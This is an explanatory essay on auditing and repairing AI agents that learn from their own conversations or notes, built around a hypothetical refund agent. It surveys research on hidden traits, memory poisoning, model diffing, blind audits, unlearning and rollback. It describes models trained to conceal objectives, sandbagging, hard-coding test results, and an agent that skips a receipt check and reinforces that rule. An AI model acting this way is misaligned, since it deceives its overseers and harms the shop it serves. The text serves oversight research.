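The main condition for the effect is that teacher and student usually have to start from the same weights. The refund agent meets this condition because the supplier trains it on conversations it wrote itself. Normally this would only reinforce traits the agent already has, but the supplier also selects the conversations by reward, and selection can transmit traits too. Hu and colleagues describe a technique that picks the examples from existing preference data that agree most with a secret prompt. Training on those examples transmits the behavior specified in the prompt. It is an open question whether customer ratings could accidentally have a similar effect.

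Software can sometimes read data that people can't. Hu and colleagues' method SALVE, which looks for the system prompt that best explains a dataset, has some theory behind it. Suppose a model produced the data under a prompt s*. The expected loss of any other prompt s on this data is then

L(s) = constant + KL(s*, s)

where KL measures how far the model's outputs under s differ from its outputs under s*. It is zero if s is the true prompt and, under mild conditions, positive otherwise, so a perfect search would recover the prompt. In practice the search is approximate. It still named the trait when unrelated data was mixed in, as long as the mixture changed the student's behaviour, but it was less reliable when the trait came from altering the teacher's activations instead of its prompt. On the refund conversations, SALVE would probably produce a description of a polite customer-service agent.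 A rule that applies to a handful of customers explains very little of the data, so the search has little reason to include it.

### Testing the model before and after

An overseer can also ignore the data and send the same messages to both checkpoints. A person or another model then compares the replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), this method found harmful advice from a model with emergent misalignment, and undocumented differences between the preview and stable versions of a Gemini model. It missed that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in the replies to the 1,000 test prompts. It reported side effects of the fine-tuning instead.

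Testing the checkpoint from before the update is an important part of finding out what the update taught. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* criticises safety benchmarks that measure a model only once, because they can't separate what fine-tuning changed from what the model already did. The paper also pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, which helps show whether the harmful content or fine-tuning in general caused the change.

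The lawyer rule would be easy to miss for the same reason as the assumption about women. Suppose that one customer in 500 has no receipt and mentions a lawyer. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain two such customers on average, and the chance that it contains none is

(499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

or about one in seven. Even with two of them in the sample, a reader would have to notice two odd refunds among 1,000 pairs of replies. An overseer who already suspects lawyers can write 50 such messages and have a clear answer within minutes.

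### Comparing what happens inside the two models

Comparing activations doesn't require the right prompt. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues feed the same random web text to a model before and after fine-tuning. The text has nothing to do with the training. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

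1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of text and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the samples. This gives one list of numbers, a vector, for each of the five positions.
3. Insert each vector into the model while it processes a short artificial prompt, and record which words it then predicts.
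4. Add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.

One of the models had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the vector was added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something close to a baking manual.

Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six showed emergent misalignment. Six had been trained to play a game in which they hint at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. GPT-5 acted as the investigator and tried to identify the purpose of each model's training. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the answer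 identified the broad topic and 4 or more that it included specific details.

| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| No traces, and 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The investigator used the traces to identify the model's love of cats without asking the model anything. Someone reading the model's training data would have seen only numbers.

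The method does much better on broad topics than on details. Minder and colleagues also warn that these models are unusually easy to investigate. They think the traces are a form of overfitting, because every training example shares a theme and the model learns to keep that theme slightly active all the time. When they removed this constant component, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces a lot, even at one unrelated document for every ten on the topic. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average score was no longer above 2. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or no traces. Results from narrowly trained models may therefore be a poor guide to how readable broader training is.

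Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get further with mixed data by comparing the models' predictions. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token v in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, ℓ. For a stretch of text x, they compute

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x, fine-tuned) − ℓᵥ(x, original)

and keep the tokens whose scores rose most. They repeat this at, say, 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts and count which tokens come up most often. Even if the fine-tuned model never actually writes "cake" in an unrelated text, the score for "cake" may have gone up. This method beat the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, including twice as much unrelated text as training text.

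Its output is a list of words, which an overseer still has to interpret. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model with 52 hidden biases and found words related to at least a third of them. One was "chocolate", which matched the model's belief that the models that score answers in training prefer recipes with chocolate. Making that match is easy with the list of biases at hand, but much harder without it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar limit. Scanning a trained model's predictions for suspiciously likely words almost perfectly separated models with a hidden single-word trait from comparison models, but it failed on a trait that was a behaviour.

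Other methods break activations down into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and look for ones that are new or stronger after training. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) used one such method to isolate the features that caused the trained behaviour in ten fine-tuned models, but again the training was narrow. It can also be hard to tell whether a feature comes from the fine-tuning or from the text used in the comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a partial remedy of running each model on each kind of text and keeping only the features that appear when the fine-tuned model processes the fine-tuning data.

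It is even possible to work on the weight changes themselves. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher. Each run gives an update Δⱼ. A hidden trait of the teacher should appear in all the updates to about the same degree, while the skills for each task vary. They estimate the direction of the trait as

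û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average update and S measures how much the updates vary in each direction. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks whatever varies a lot and leaves what is consistent. They then push the model along û and see what it starts talking about. In tests with animal preferences, this revealed the animal without anyone telling the method what to look for.

The calculation always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to check what that direction does. The calculation also depends on the trait being incidental to the tasks. The lawyer rule is a poor target because it affects how the agent does its job and may come from a single batch. A general softness towards customers, present in every batch, would be a better target.

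### Tools that describe the change in words

An overseer still has to interpret a list of words or a direction in weight space, so some researchers have trained models to do the interpreting. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. In one demonstration, a model plays a game in which it must hint at the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle must identify the word from that model's activations. The oracles could also recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a model, although they had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

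*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) presents a method for getting a fine-tuned model to describe how it was changed. The researchers make many fine-tuned variants of one model and write questions about each, such as what topic it was trained on, along with the correct answers. They then train a single adapter so that any variant answers correctly when the adapter is attached. The overseer attaches the adapter to a new variant and asks it the same kind of question.

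With both tools, the answer depends on the question. "What topic have you been trained on?" might well get the answer "customer refunds", which is correct but useless. The describer can also be faulty. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is about oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after fine-tuning, possibly the ones an auditor needs. An answer from either tool is best treated as a lead to check with ordinary tests.

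### Blind audits

Most of these experiments test one method at a time. In a blind audit, investigators get a model that somebody has tampered with and have to find out how. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known blind audit in 2025, using the original version of the model with 52 biases. They taught the model what scoring models supposedly like, then trained it to hide what it had learned. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

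In a second audit from 2025, Taylor and colleagues supplied five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditing team classified only one of the five correctly.

A few human teams can't show which tools work, and people who already know the answer can't repeat an audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI investigator to audit 56 purpose-built models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. For each behaviour, two models learned from documents describing it and two from example conversations demonstrating it. All the models were then trained not to confess, each by one of two methods. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit succeeded if any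 of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals generally did worse than this, and some made the investigator less successful than chat alone. Success also depended heavily on how the suspect model had been trained. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

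Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the investigator didn't use it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding expected test results. A tool pointed to features for competitive programming, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles.

The behaviour most like the lawyer rule is what Sheshadri and colleagues call contextual optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of testing how it treated them. This method succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on a model trained on conversations, even though that training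 had adjusted only the model's own replies.

These results are only a rough guide to the refund agent. Nobody has trained it to keep the lawyer rule secret, which should make it easier to audit. Its supplier can also compare it with an earlier checkpoint, θ₀, which none of the tools in AuditBench did. On the other hand, each AuditBench model had a single planted behaviour, learned from thousands of examples.

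### Would an overseer find the lawyer rule?

How well an overseer can find out what a weight update taught depends largely on what they suspect at the start. The verdicts below are estimates, since nobody has run these methods on a case like this.

| Method | Would it find the rule? | What the searcher has to suspect first |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the conversations | Probably, if session 400 is still on file and someone checks payments against policy | That a highly rated session can break the rules |
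| Random messages to both checkpoints | Probably not | Nothing, but it takes luck |
| Messages about lawyers to both checkpoints | Almost certainly | Lawyers |
| Activation or word-score differences | They might show "refund", and "lawyer" if the batch had many such cases | That the word is linked to a skipped check |
| Tools that describe activations | Perhaps | Enough to ask about exceptions to the receipt rule |
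| Having the agent write customers' messages | Perhaps | That certain customers get special treatment |

The searcher can suspect that the receipt check has weakened without guessing the word "lawyer", and test it with 40 different excuses and threats, one of which mentions a lawyer. Sending 25 messages for each makes 1,000 tests, as many as in the random sample, but with a far better chance of finding the change. This works because the shop has a written policy to test against. If the agent had learned something that no policy mentions, such as being slightly less helpful to customers who write in broken English, the overseer might never think to test for it.

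The word "opaque" is too strong for narrow updates. If a supplier trains a small adapter on one subject and keeps the original model, an overseer has a good chance of identifying the subject, and can even detect a preference hidden in training data made up of lists of numbers. The details of what the update taught are harder to recover, and a rule with an unusual trigger is harder still to find.

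What an update taught is likely to be much harder to find in an agent that keeps learning from everything its users do. Cursor's loop for Composer, for instance, is closer to the broad training in which Minder and colleagues found little or no trace. If 1% of a batch involved lawyers, the ratio of relevant to unrelated data would be 1 to 99, whereas the most diluted mixture that Kocher and colleagues tried was 1 to 2. A supplier could compare each checkpoint with the one before, which keeps the differences small, but a habit that builds up over 50 updates might never stand out in any of them. The supplier would therefore also have to compare the latest checkpoint with θ₀, the weights at release, and that difference mixes together everything learned since then.

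## Tracing, correcting and undoing what was learned

Once the overseer knows that the refund agent pays customers who have no receipt, they have to find what caused the payments, remove it, find whatever the agent derived from it, restore a good state, and check that the repair worked. With the notes version, they can do most of these steps if the right records exist. With the weights version, they can easily restore an earlier state, but removing a single lesson is very hard.

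### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Provenance is the record of who or what wrote a memory entry, when, and from which source. For the lawyer line, it would name the agent as the writer, session 400 as the time, and the customer's message as the source. Version history is the series of earlier copies that show the memory file as it stood after any given session. The software has to create both before anyone knows that something is wrong.

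Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, turn such records into five requirements:

- **Write authorization.** Every entry has an authenticated source and passed a permission check when the system stored it.
- **Provenance visibility.** An auditor can trace every entry to the event that first produced it, through any summaries or merges in between.
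- **Principal-scoped retrieval.** The system only loads entries that the person making the request has permission to see.
- **Rollbackability.** The system keeps recovery points from which it can restore an earlier memory, while respecting any deletions since then.
- **Verified forgetting.** After a deletion, tests recover the deleted content no more often than a limit set in advance.

These are specifications, and Lin and colleagues don't test a system that meets all five. They note that the published description of Mem0, an open-source memory layer, doesn't include a protocol for write authorization or rollback. Write authorization might not have stopped the lawyer line, because the agent had permission to write notes. Provenance and rollback are more useful here because they help after a bad entry has been saved.

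### Finding the entry responsible

If the shop logs which notes the agent loads in each session, the overseer can start from a bad payment and list the notes, perhaps a dozen, that were in the context window at the time. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automates the next step by giving each memory two scores.

The first score measures whether a memory caused the harm. It applies the deletion test described earlier to each memory m, using the request q that led to the harmful output:

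influence(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ₘ)

Here y is the agent's original output, y₋ₘ is its output without the memory, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The lawyer line scores 1 − 0 = 1 if deleting it stops the payment, and a note scores 0 if the payment still goes through without it. If there are several bad payments, the software adds up the scores.

The second score measures how badly a memory fits in with the rest of the store. A small language model judges whether pairs of memories contradict each other, and the score adds up the contradictions between m and its neighbours n:

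anomaly(m) = Σ w(m, n) · sim(m, n)

where w is the degree of contradiction and sim is the similarity in meaning. The lawyer line would score highly if the file also contained "always ask for a receipt", since the two notes are about the same thing and disagree. MemAudit puts both scores on a common scale, combines them as

α · influence + (1 − α) · anomaly

with α = 0.6, and removes the memories that rank highest. It makes all the deletions at the end, so that one deletion can't distort the score of the next memory.

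Tan and colleagues tested this on MINJA, an attack that plants entries through ordinary conversation. In one task, the planted entries made an agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions containing the word "food". In the other, they steered an online shopping agent towards a particular DenTek product when a customer wanted a toothbrush. With GPT-4o, MemAudit reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% in the question task and from 83.3% to 0% in the shopping task. Deleting the same number of memories at random didn't help. Using only the influence score left 32% of the attacks in the question task working, and using only the anomaly score left 46%.

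The result of 0% depends heavily on the choice of α. When α was 0.4, 34% of the attacks on GPT-4o's answers still worked, and at 0.8, 29% did. An auditor of a new agent wouldn't know the best value in advance, so they should probably expect an imperfect clean-up. DeepSeek's result on the questions is also uncertain, because the paper reports an attack success rate after the audit of 10% in the main comparison and 0% in another, for the same share of planted memories.

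MemAudit stops working when the planted memories are dense. These are the attack's success rates on the questions after an audit:

| Share of memories that are planted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

In the shopping task, the method worked when 15% of the memories were planted but failed at 24%. To see why, suppose two of the refund agent's notes contain the lawyer rule. If either is deleted, the other still causes the payment, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0 for influence. The anomaly score also becomes less useful, because bad notes that agree no longer look odd. An overseer could delete suspect notes two at a time, but a store of 1,000 notes has 499,500 pairs. When the method fails, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the store or cleaning all of it.

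An agent could get into this state without an attacker, by writing down the same bad lesson many times. MemAudit also has to start from a harmful event that somebody has noticed, so there is nothing to replay if nobody at the shop checks the refunds.

### Deleting an entry and everything made from it

Deleting the right note may leave copies of its content elsewhere. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant saves a summary of the day and a separate fact, both containing the code. A week later it uses the summary to update her profile. If Alice asks the assistant to forget her message and the software deletes only that message, the code is still in three other places. It may also survive in a backup, in the search index, and in parts of the database file marked as free but not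 yet overwritten. Ameur and colleagues found that Mem0's delete operation itself wrote the old text into a history table.

Researchers measured how much information survives deletion by planting 71 invented secrets in ten long conversations and having a language model with 7 billion weights write the memories. They then deleted the messages and acted as an attacker who had stolen every file and the current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the secrets, or at least what they were about. Giving each entry its own key and destroying the keys of the deleted messages removed the leftover data on disk, but the attacker still recovered 67. The model had copied the exact secret into another memory in 60 cases.

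Their own system, LinEra, encrypts each derived memory with a key computed from the keys of its parents:

key(d) = H(key(p₁), …, key(pₘ), own secret)

The parents p₁ to pₘ are all the messages and memories in the model's context when it wrote d, and H is a function that can't be computed if any input is missing. Destroying the key of Alice's message therefore makes the summary, the fact and the profile entry unreadable, along with their copies in old backups, without anyone having to find them first. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

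The price is that LinEra also deletes memories that have nothing to do with the secret, simply because the model had the message in view when it wrote them. If a memory depends on f conversation turns and the user forgets a random share p of all turns, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

If each turn has a 1% chance of being forgotten, a memory that depends on 4 turns has a 96% chance of surviving, and one that depends on 180 turns has a 16% chance. In the experiments, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions with earlier summaries in view, but only 3.8% when it wrote notes from four turns at a time. The agent can write new summaries from the remaining messages, but this takes more model calls.

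Ameur and colleagues also tried a narrower rule that counts only the three most similar items in the context as parents. It deleted far fewer memories, but the topics of 13 secrets leaked when the rule was used with whole-session summaries. Someone overseeing a notes file faces the same choice between deleting too much and missing something.

A bad lesson can spread through notes as a secret can. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that wrote skills after completing tasks and used them in later rounds. Its performance eventually fell as harmful skills accumulated, and removing the ones the researchers identified recovered only 17% of the loss. The agent had written later skills with the harmful ones in its context, and these descendants kept some of the flawed reasoning. Existing skill libraries don't record which skills were in the agent's context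 when it wrote a new one, so there was no practical way to find all the descendants. Lin and colleagues report that also removing every descendant, in a test where the researchers knew which ones they were, recovered more of the loss but not all of it.

### Keeping the notes that have other support

Some notes that descend from a bad note are true and useful. Suppose the agent had the lawyer line in its context when it wrote "this customer's parcel arrived damaged". If the courier's report confirms the damage, there is no reason to delete that note. But another note, "refund this customer quickly next time", might have no support except the lawyer line.

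Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built a repair method around this distinction:

1. Build a graph of which memories, claims and tool results led to which later ones, using records made while the agent ran.
2. Follow the links forward from the faulty memory. A step doesn't count as affected just because it happened later.
3. Keep any affected item that also has support from a source outside the affected part of the graph.
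4. Delete the faulty memory and quarantine the unsupported memories that still contain its false details, which keeps them available for an audit but stops the agent from loading them.
5. Rerun the affected steps that the final answer depends on.

On 150 test cases in shopping, travel and customer support, this method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. It kept all the harmless memories and needed 41.8% fewer model calls. But the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% when the language model judged.

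This may be partly because the support check is fairly lenient. It would keep a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget even if the reliable source supported only the destination. The refund agent could keep a bad payment rule in the same way, because half of the note is about a real damaged parcel. The tests also assume that someone has already identified the faulty memory and that the software recorded every link, so a shop with ordinary chat logs couldn't expect the same results.

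### Going back to an earlier version

If the overseer can't separate the good notes from the bad ones, they can restore an earlier version of the whole file. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of an agent's entire memory every time the agent writes to it. Restoring a snapshot by its version number brings back exactly the memory the agent had then and removes later versions from the history.

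The system also accepts requests in plain language, such as undoing everything since a change of plan, but it finds the right snapshot much less reliably this way. It picked the correct one 20.5% of the time on one benchmark and less than 40% of the time on the other. An overseer who knows from the provenance record that the trouble started in session 400 should restore the version from session 399 by number.

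Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain point works badly. Su and colleagues asked a small Llama model to answer questions as if later conversations had never happened. It scored 2.3% on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when they gave it the instruction but left its memory unchanged, and 36.1% after they restored the earlier memory.

Restoring an old file can also bring back information that somebody has since had deleted. If a customer had the shop erase her address after session 600, the snapshot from session 399 may still contain it. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback as

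live memory after rollback to t₀ = Pₜ(live memory at t₀)

where Pₜ applies all the deletions and access rules in force today. In a text memory this is practical, because the software can go through the restored notes and delete her address again.

### Tracing and removing a lesson in the weights

The weights version has no entry to delete, so the overseer has to begin with the training data. Training-data attribution estimates which examples made a particular output more likely. One common method, influence functions, scores a training example z by its effect on an output q:

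influence(z, q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L describes how the model's loss on that example changes as the weights change, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. If the score is positive, training on z made q more probable. For the refund agent, q would be the payment to a customer without a receipt, and session 400 would ideally rank first among the training conversations. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied an approximation of this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. But the approximations are a problem, and in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests.

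A better test is to go back to the checkpoint from session 399 and repeat the next update without session 400. If the new model asks for receipts, session 400 caused the change. Repeating a model's original training takes a lot of compute, but repeating one small batch may be quite practical, since Cursor's whole update cycle for Composer takes about five hours. The test works best when the supplier suspects only a few sessions.

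Knowing the cause doesn't remove its effect from the current weights. Model editing tries to change one fact directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treats a matrix W inside the network as a kind of lookup table, where the model's internal representation k of a subject leads to a value v. To make the model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the method computes a small change to the matrix so that

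W′k = v′

where v′ leads the model to say "Rome", while the results for other subjects change as little as possible. This suits a fact about a named thing. The lawyer rule has no such subject, because it is a tendency to skip a check in certain conversations, and it isn't clear which k an editor would choose.

Even for facts, editing is less dependable than early tests suggested. Yang, Sun and colleagues found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) that edits worked 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, while earlier evaluations had reported over 95%. Many of those evaluations had fed the model parts of the correct answer while it was replying. The methods also failed badly when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row. This is a serious limit for an agent that learns every day, because it could need many corrections.

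Unlearning is a broader attempt to remove knowledge or behaviour from weights without full retraining. A typical method trains the model to do worse on the material it should forget while keeping its performance on everything else:

minimise −L(forget) + λ · L(retain)

The second term limits side effects. A larger λ protects the model's other abilities more strongly, but it can also leave the weight change so small that the forgotten material comes back easily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to fewer digits, which can erase small changes. Models trained with a protective term of this kind kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

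More training can also undo unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues reversed leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. They were trying to recover the removed knowledge, so ordinary updates might not bring it back so quickly. But the refund agent's supplier keeps training the model on new conversations, and some of that training may again reward quick payments to angry customers.

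Removing a fact from an agent's weights does little good if the agent can still look it up and learn it again. The AUBench benchmark (Lin et al., 2026) tests forgetting across an agent's weights, stored memory and tools.

### What each rollback costs

Weights allow an exact rollback. If the supplier saved the checkpoint from session 399, loading it restores every weight to its earlier value and removes the lawyer rule completely. But there is no reliable way to remove that rule from the weights and keep what the agent learned afterwards. Text memory allows both a full rollback and the removal of a single rule, provided that the software kept the necessary records.

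To see why subtraction doesn't solve the problem, suppose that the supplier updates the refund agent after every session. The weights after session 1,000 are then

θ₁₀₀₀ = θ₃₉₉ + Δ₄₀₀ + Δ₄₀₁ + … + Δ₁₀₀₀

The supplier could save Δ₄₀₀ and subtract it later. But every later update started from weights that already contained Δ₄₀₀ and used conversations with an agent that had already learned the lawyer rule, so those updates may contain the rule too. Restoring θ₃₉₉ removes the bad lesson entirely, but also discards what the agent learned in the 600 later sessions. The supplier can retrain on those sessions, but must first remove the conversations in which the rule led to a payment.

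For the notes version, assume that the agent writes one note of 40 words every two sessions. That makes 300 notes after session 400, plus the lawyer line. Assume also that retrieval loaded the lawyer line in 40 later sessions, in which the agent wrote 20 notes, and that it wrote another 10 with one of those 20 in its context. If provenance records all this, the overseer has to deal with

1 + 20 + 10 = 31 notes

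and the other 270 can stay. The 31 notes contain 1,240 words, which take about five minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a person can also keep those that are harmless.

This advantage nearly disappears if the software loads the whole file in every session, as it would for a short notes file. The agent would then have written all 300 later notes with the lawyer line loaded, so the strict rule would delete all of them. But a reviewer could still read all 12,040 words in about 48 minutes and keep the notes that are true, which nobody can do with 600 weight updates.

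Adapters lie between the two. Suppose the supplier leaves the main model alone and trains a new adapter for every 100 sessions, each on top of the ones before. Session 400 falls in the fourth. The supplier can remove that adapter exactly, but the next six learned to work with it in place and may also have learned the rule. Removing all seven loses the learning from 700 sessions, more than restoring the checkpoint from session 399 would lose.

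If the supplier instead trains each adapter separately on the original model, it can discard the fourth and keep the rest. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a related design in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), which splits the training data among several models so that deleting an example means retraining only the model that used it. But each adapter or model then learns from less data and can't build on what the others have learned. Separate training also doesn't help if the lawyer rule had already affected the conversations in the later batches.

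| Repair, using the invented numbers above | What the shop loses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the weights from session 399 | The bad lesson and 600 later sessions of learning | The agent learns the rule again from old conversations |
| Detach one of several separately trained adapters | 100 sessions | Later adapters learned from affected conversations |
| Delete the lawyer line and its recorded descendants | Up to 31 notes | Provenance missed a descendant |
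| Delete only the lawyer line | 1 note | Other notes still contain the rule |
| Restore the notes file from session 399 | 301 notes | Old notes that someone had since deleted come back |

None of these repairs recovers the money. If the agent paid 40 customers $60 each, the shop has lost $2,400 whichever version it uses. Both Wang and colleagues and Su and colleagues exclude such outside effects from what their systems can undo. The shop would have to find the payments in its accounts and decide whether to ask for the money back. It should do this before deleting any records, because the session logs may be the best evidence of which refunds were wrong.

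### Checking that the repair worked

The overseer can now send the repaired agent the same 50 messages about lawyers that revealed the problem. If it refuses all 50 refunds, the rule could still be there in a weaker form. When the true rate of bad refunds is r, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent tests is

(1 − r)⁵⁰

If each test message has a probability r of producing a bad result, the chance that 50 messages all come back clean is (1 − r)^50, which is 5% when r is about 5.8%. So 50 clean results rule out a rate above roughly 6% with 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300. Both figures apply only to messages like those in the test. The requirement to verify forgetting has the same limit, because the result depends on which questions the tester asks and which parts of the system they can reach.

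Running the same messages on an agent that never learned the rule, such as the checkpoint from session 399, helps show whether the repair worked. If both agents wrongly refund 3 customers out of 50, the repair has probably worked and the remaining errors have another cause. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark, AfterDeleteBench, that makes this comparison between agents that had information deleted and agents that never had it. It also checks whether the information returns to memory or appears in a later session. For the notes version, the overseer should test the agent's ordinary replies and the surviving notes, because the replies may not reveal a failed deletion if the information remains in a note that retrieval rarely loads. The weights version needs new tests after the next update, and after quantization if the supplier uses it.

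### The right to erasure

These methods must also handle requests to delete personal data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data or the person withdraws the consent it relied on. The right has exceptions, such as for records a shop must keep by law. Suppose the customer from session 400 makes a valid request.

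In the notes version, the shop has to find her name and details in the notes, the summaries, the search index and the backups. The rule "if the customer mentions a lawyer, refund at once" might remain, because it doesn't identify anyone. Or the shop could remove that rule and leave her address in another note. Correcting the agent's behaviour and erasing her data are separate jobs that need separate tests. A method like LinEra could make the data recorded as derived from her messages unreadable, but Ameur and colleagues point out that it can't erase information already in the model's weights, details about her in other messages, or copies that left the system before the request.

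For the weights version, the first question is whether the model contains her personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities should decide this case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant. The Board also said that an authority could order a developer that processed data unlawfully to erase the training data or even the model.

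If the agent can still produce the customer's details, deleting the conversation from the training data isn't enough. The supplier can restore the weights from before her first session, retrain without her data, or try unlearning the details and show that the agent no longer produces them. Han and colleagues say that correcting information stored inside a model may require another edit or retraining. Unlearned material has come back easily in experiments, so a few failed attempts to extract her address would be weak evidence that it had been erased.

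Her request also limits which old checkpoints the supplier can use. Every checkpoint trained on her conversations may contain her details, and the supplier can't delete them as it could from an old notes file. If it restores one of these checkpoints after a later incident, it may restore her data too. To keep them available for rollback, it would have to rebuild them without her conversations. If the supplier had trained a separate adapter for each customer and kept her conversations out of the shared weights from the start, it could delete her adapter and every copy of it instead.

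## Errors that build up in an agent's notes

After a repair, the refund agent goes back to work and keeps writing notes. Even if all its customers are honest and its model has no unwanted goals, a single mistaken or over-general note can make it go wrong again if it keeps acting on that note.

### How a bad note gathers support

Suppose the lawyer line is back in the file. A customer mentions a lawyer, retrieval loads the line, the agent gives a refund, and the customer leaves a top rating. The agent's record looks like more evidence for the rule. After ten such sessions, the agent might rewrite the line as "refunding at once works every time with customers who mention a lawyer". It never asked any of the ten customers for a receipt, so its records contain nothing that could count against the rule.

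Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a very similar case in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had one language model play a shop's customers and another play a service agent that remembered its past actions and ratings. Every ten rounds, they gave the agent ten test requests. Its answers stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with high ratings. With only ten requests per test, a single answer changes the score by ten percentage points, so the logs are better evidence than the exact scores.

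*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* calls the underlying tendency experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output, whether or not that output was right. The researchers compared four rules for adding records to memory. The figures are the share of tasks that three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, got right:

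| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed starting set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only what a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only what matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though the difference was tiny in the network task. The strictest rule worked best in every task, but the refund agent can't use it because its ratings measure customer satisfaction, which is a poor guide to whether the payment was correct.

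Deleting the bad note may not end the loop. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe what they call error reproduction:

faulty rule → action → record of the action → new faulty rule

If the overseer deletes the lawyer line but leaves 40 session records in which the agent paid and got a good rating, the agent may look through them for lessons and write the same rule again. The overseer therefore also has to mark those payments in the records as mistakes. The evidence for this loop is still indirect. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found associations between earlier and later rules, which are consistent with the loop but don't prove it.

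### Notes that change as the agent rewrites them

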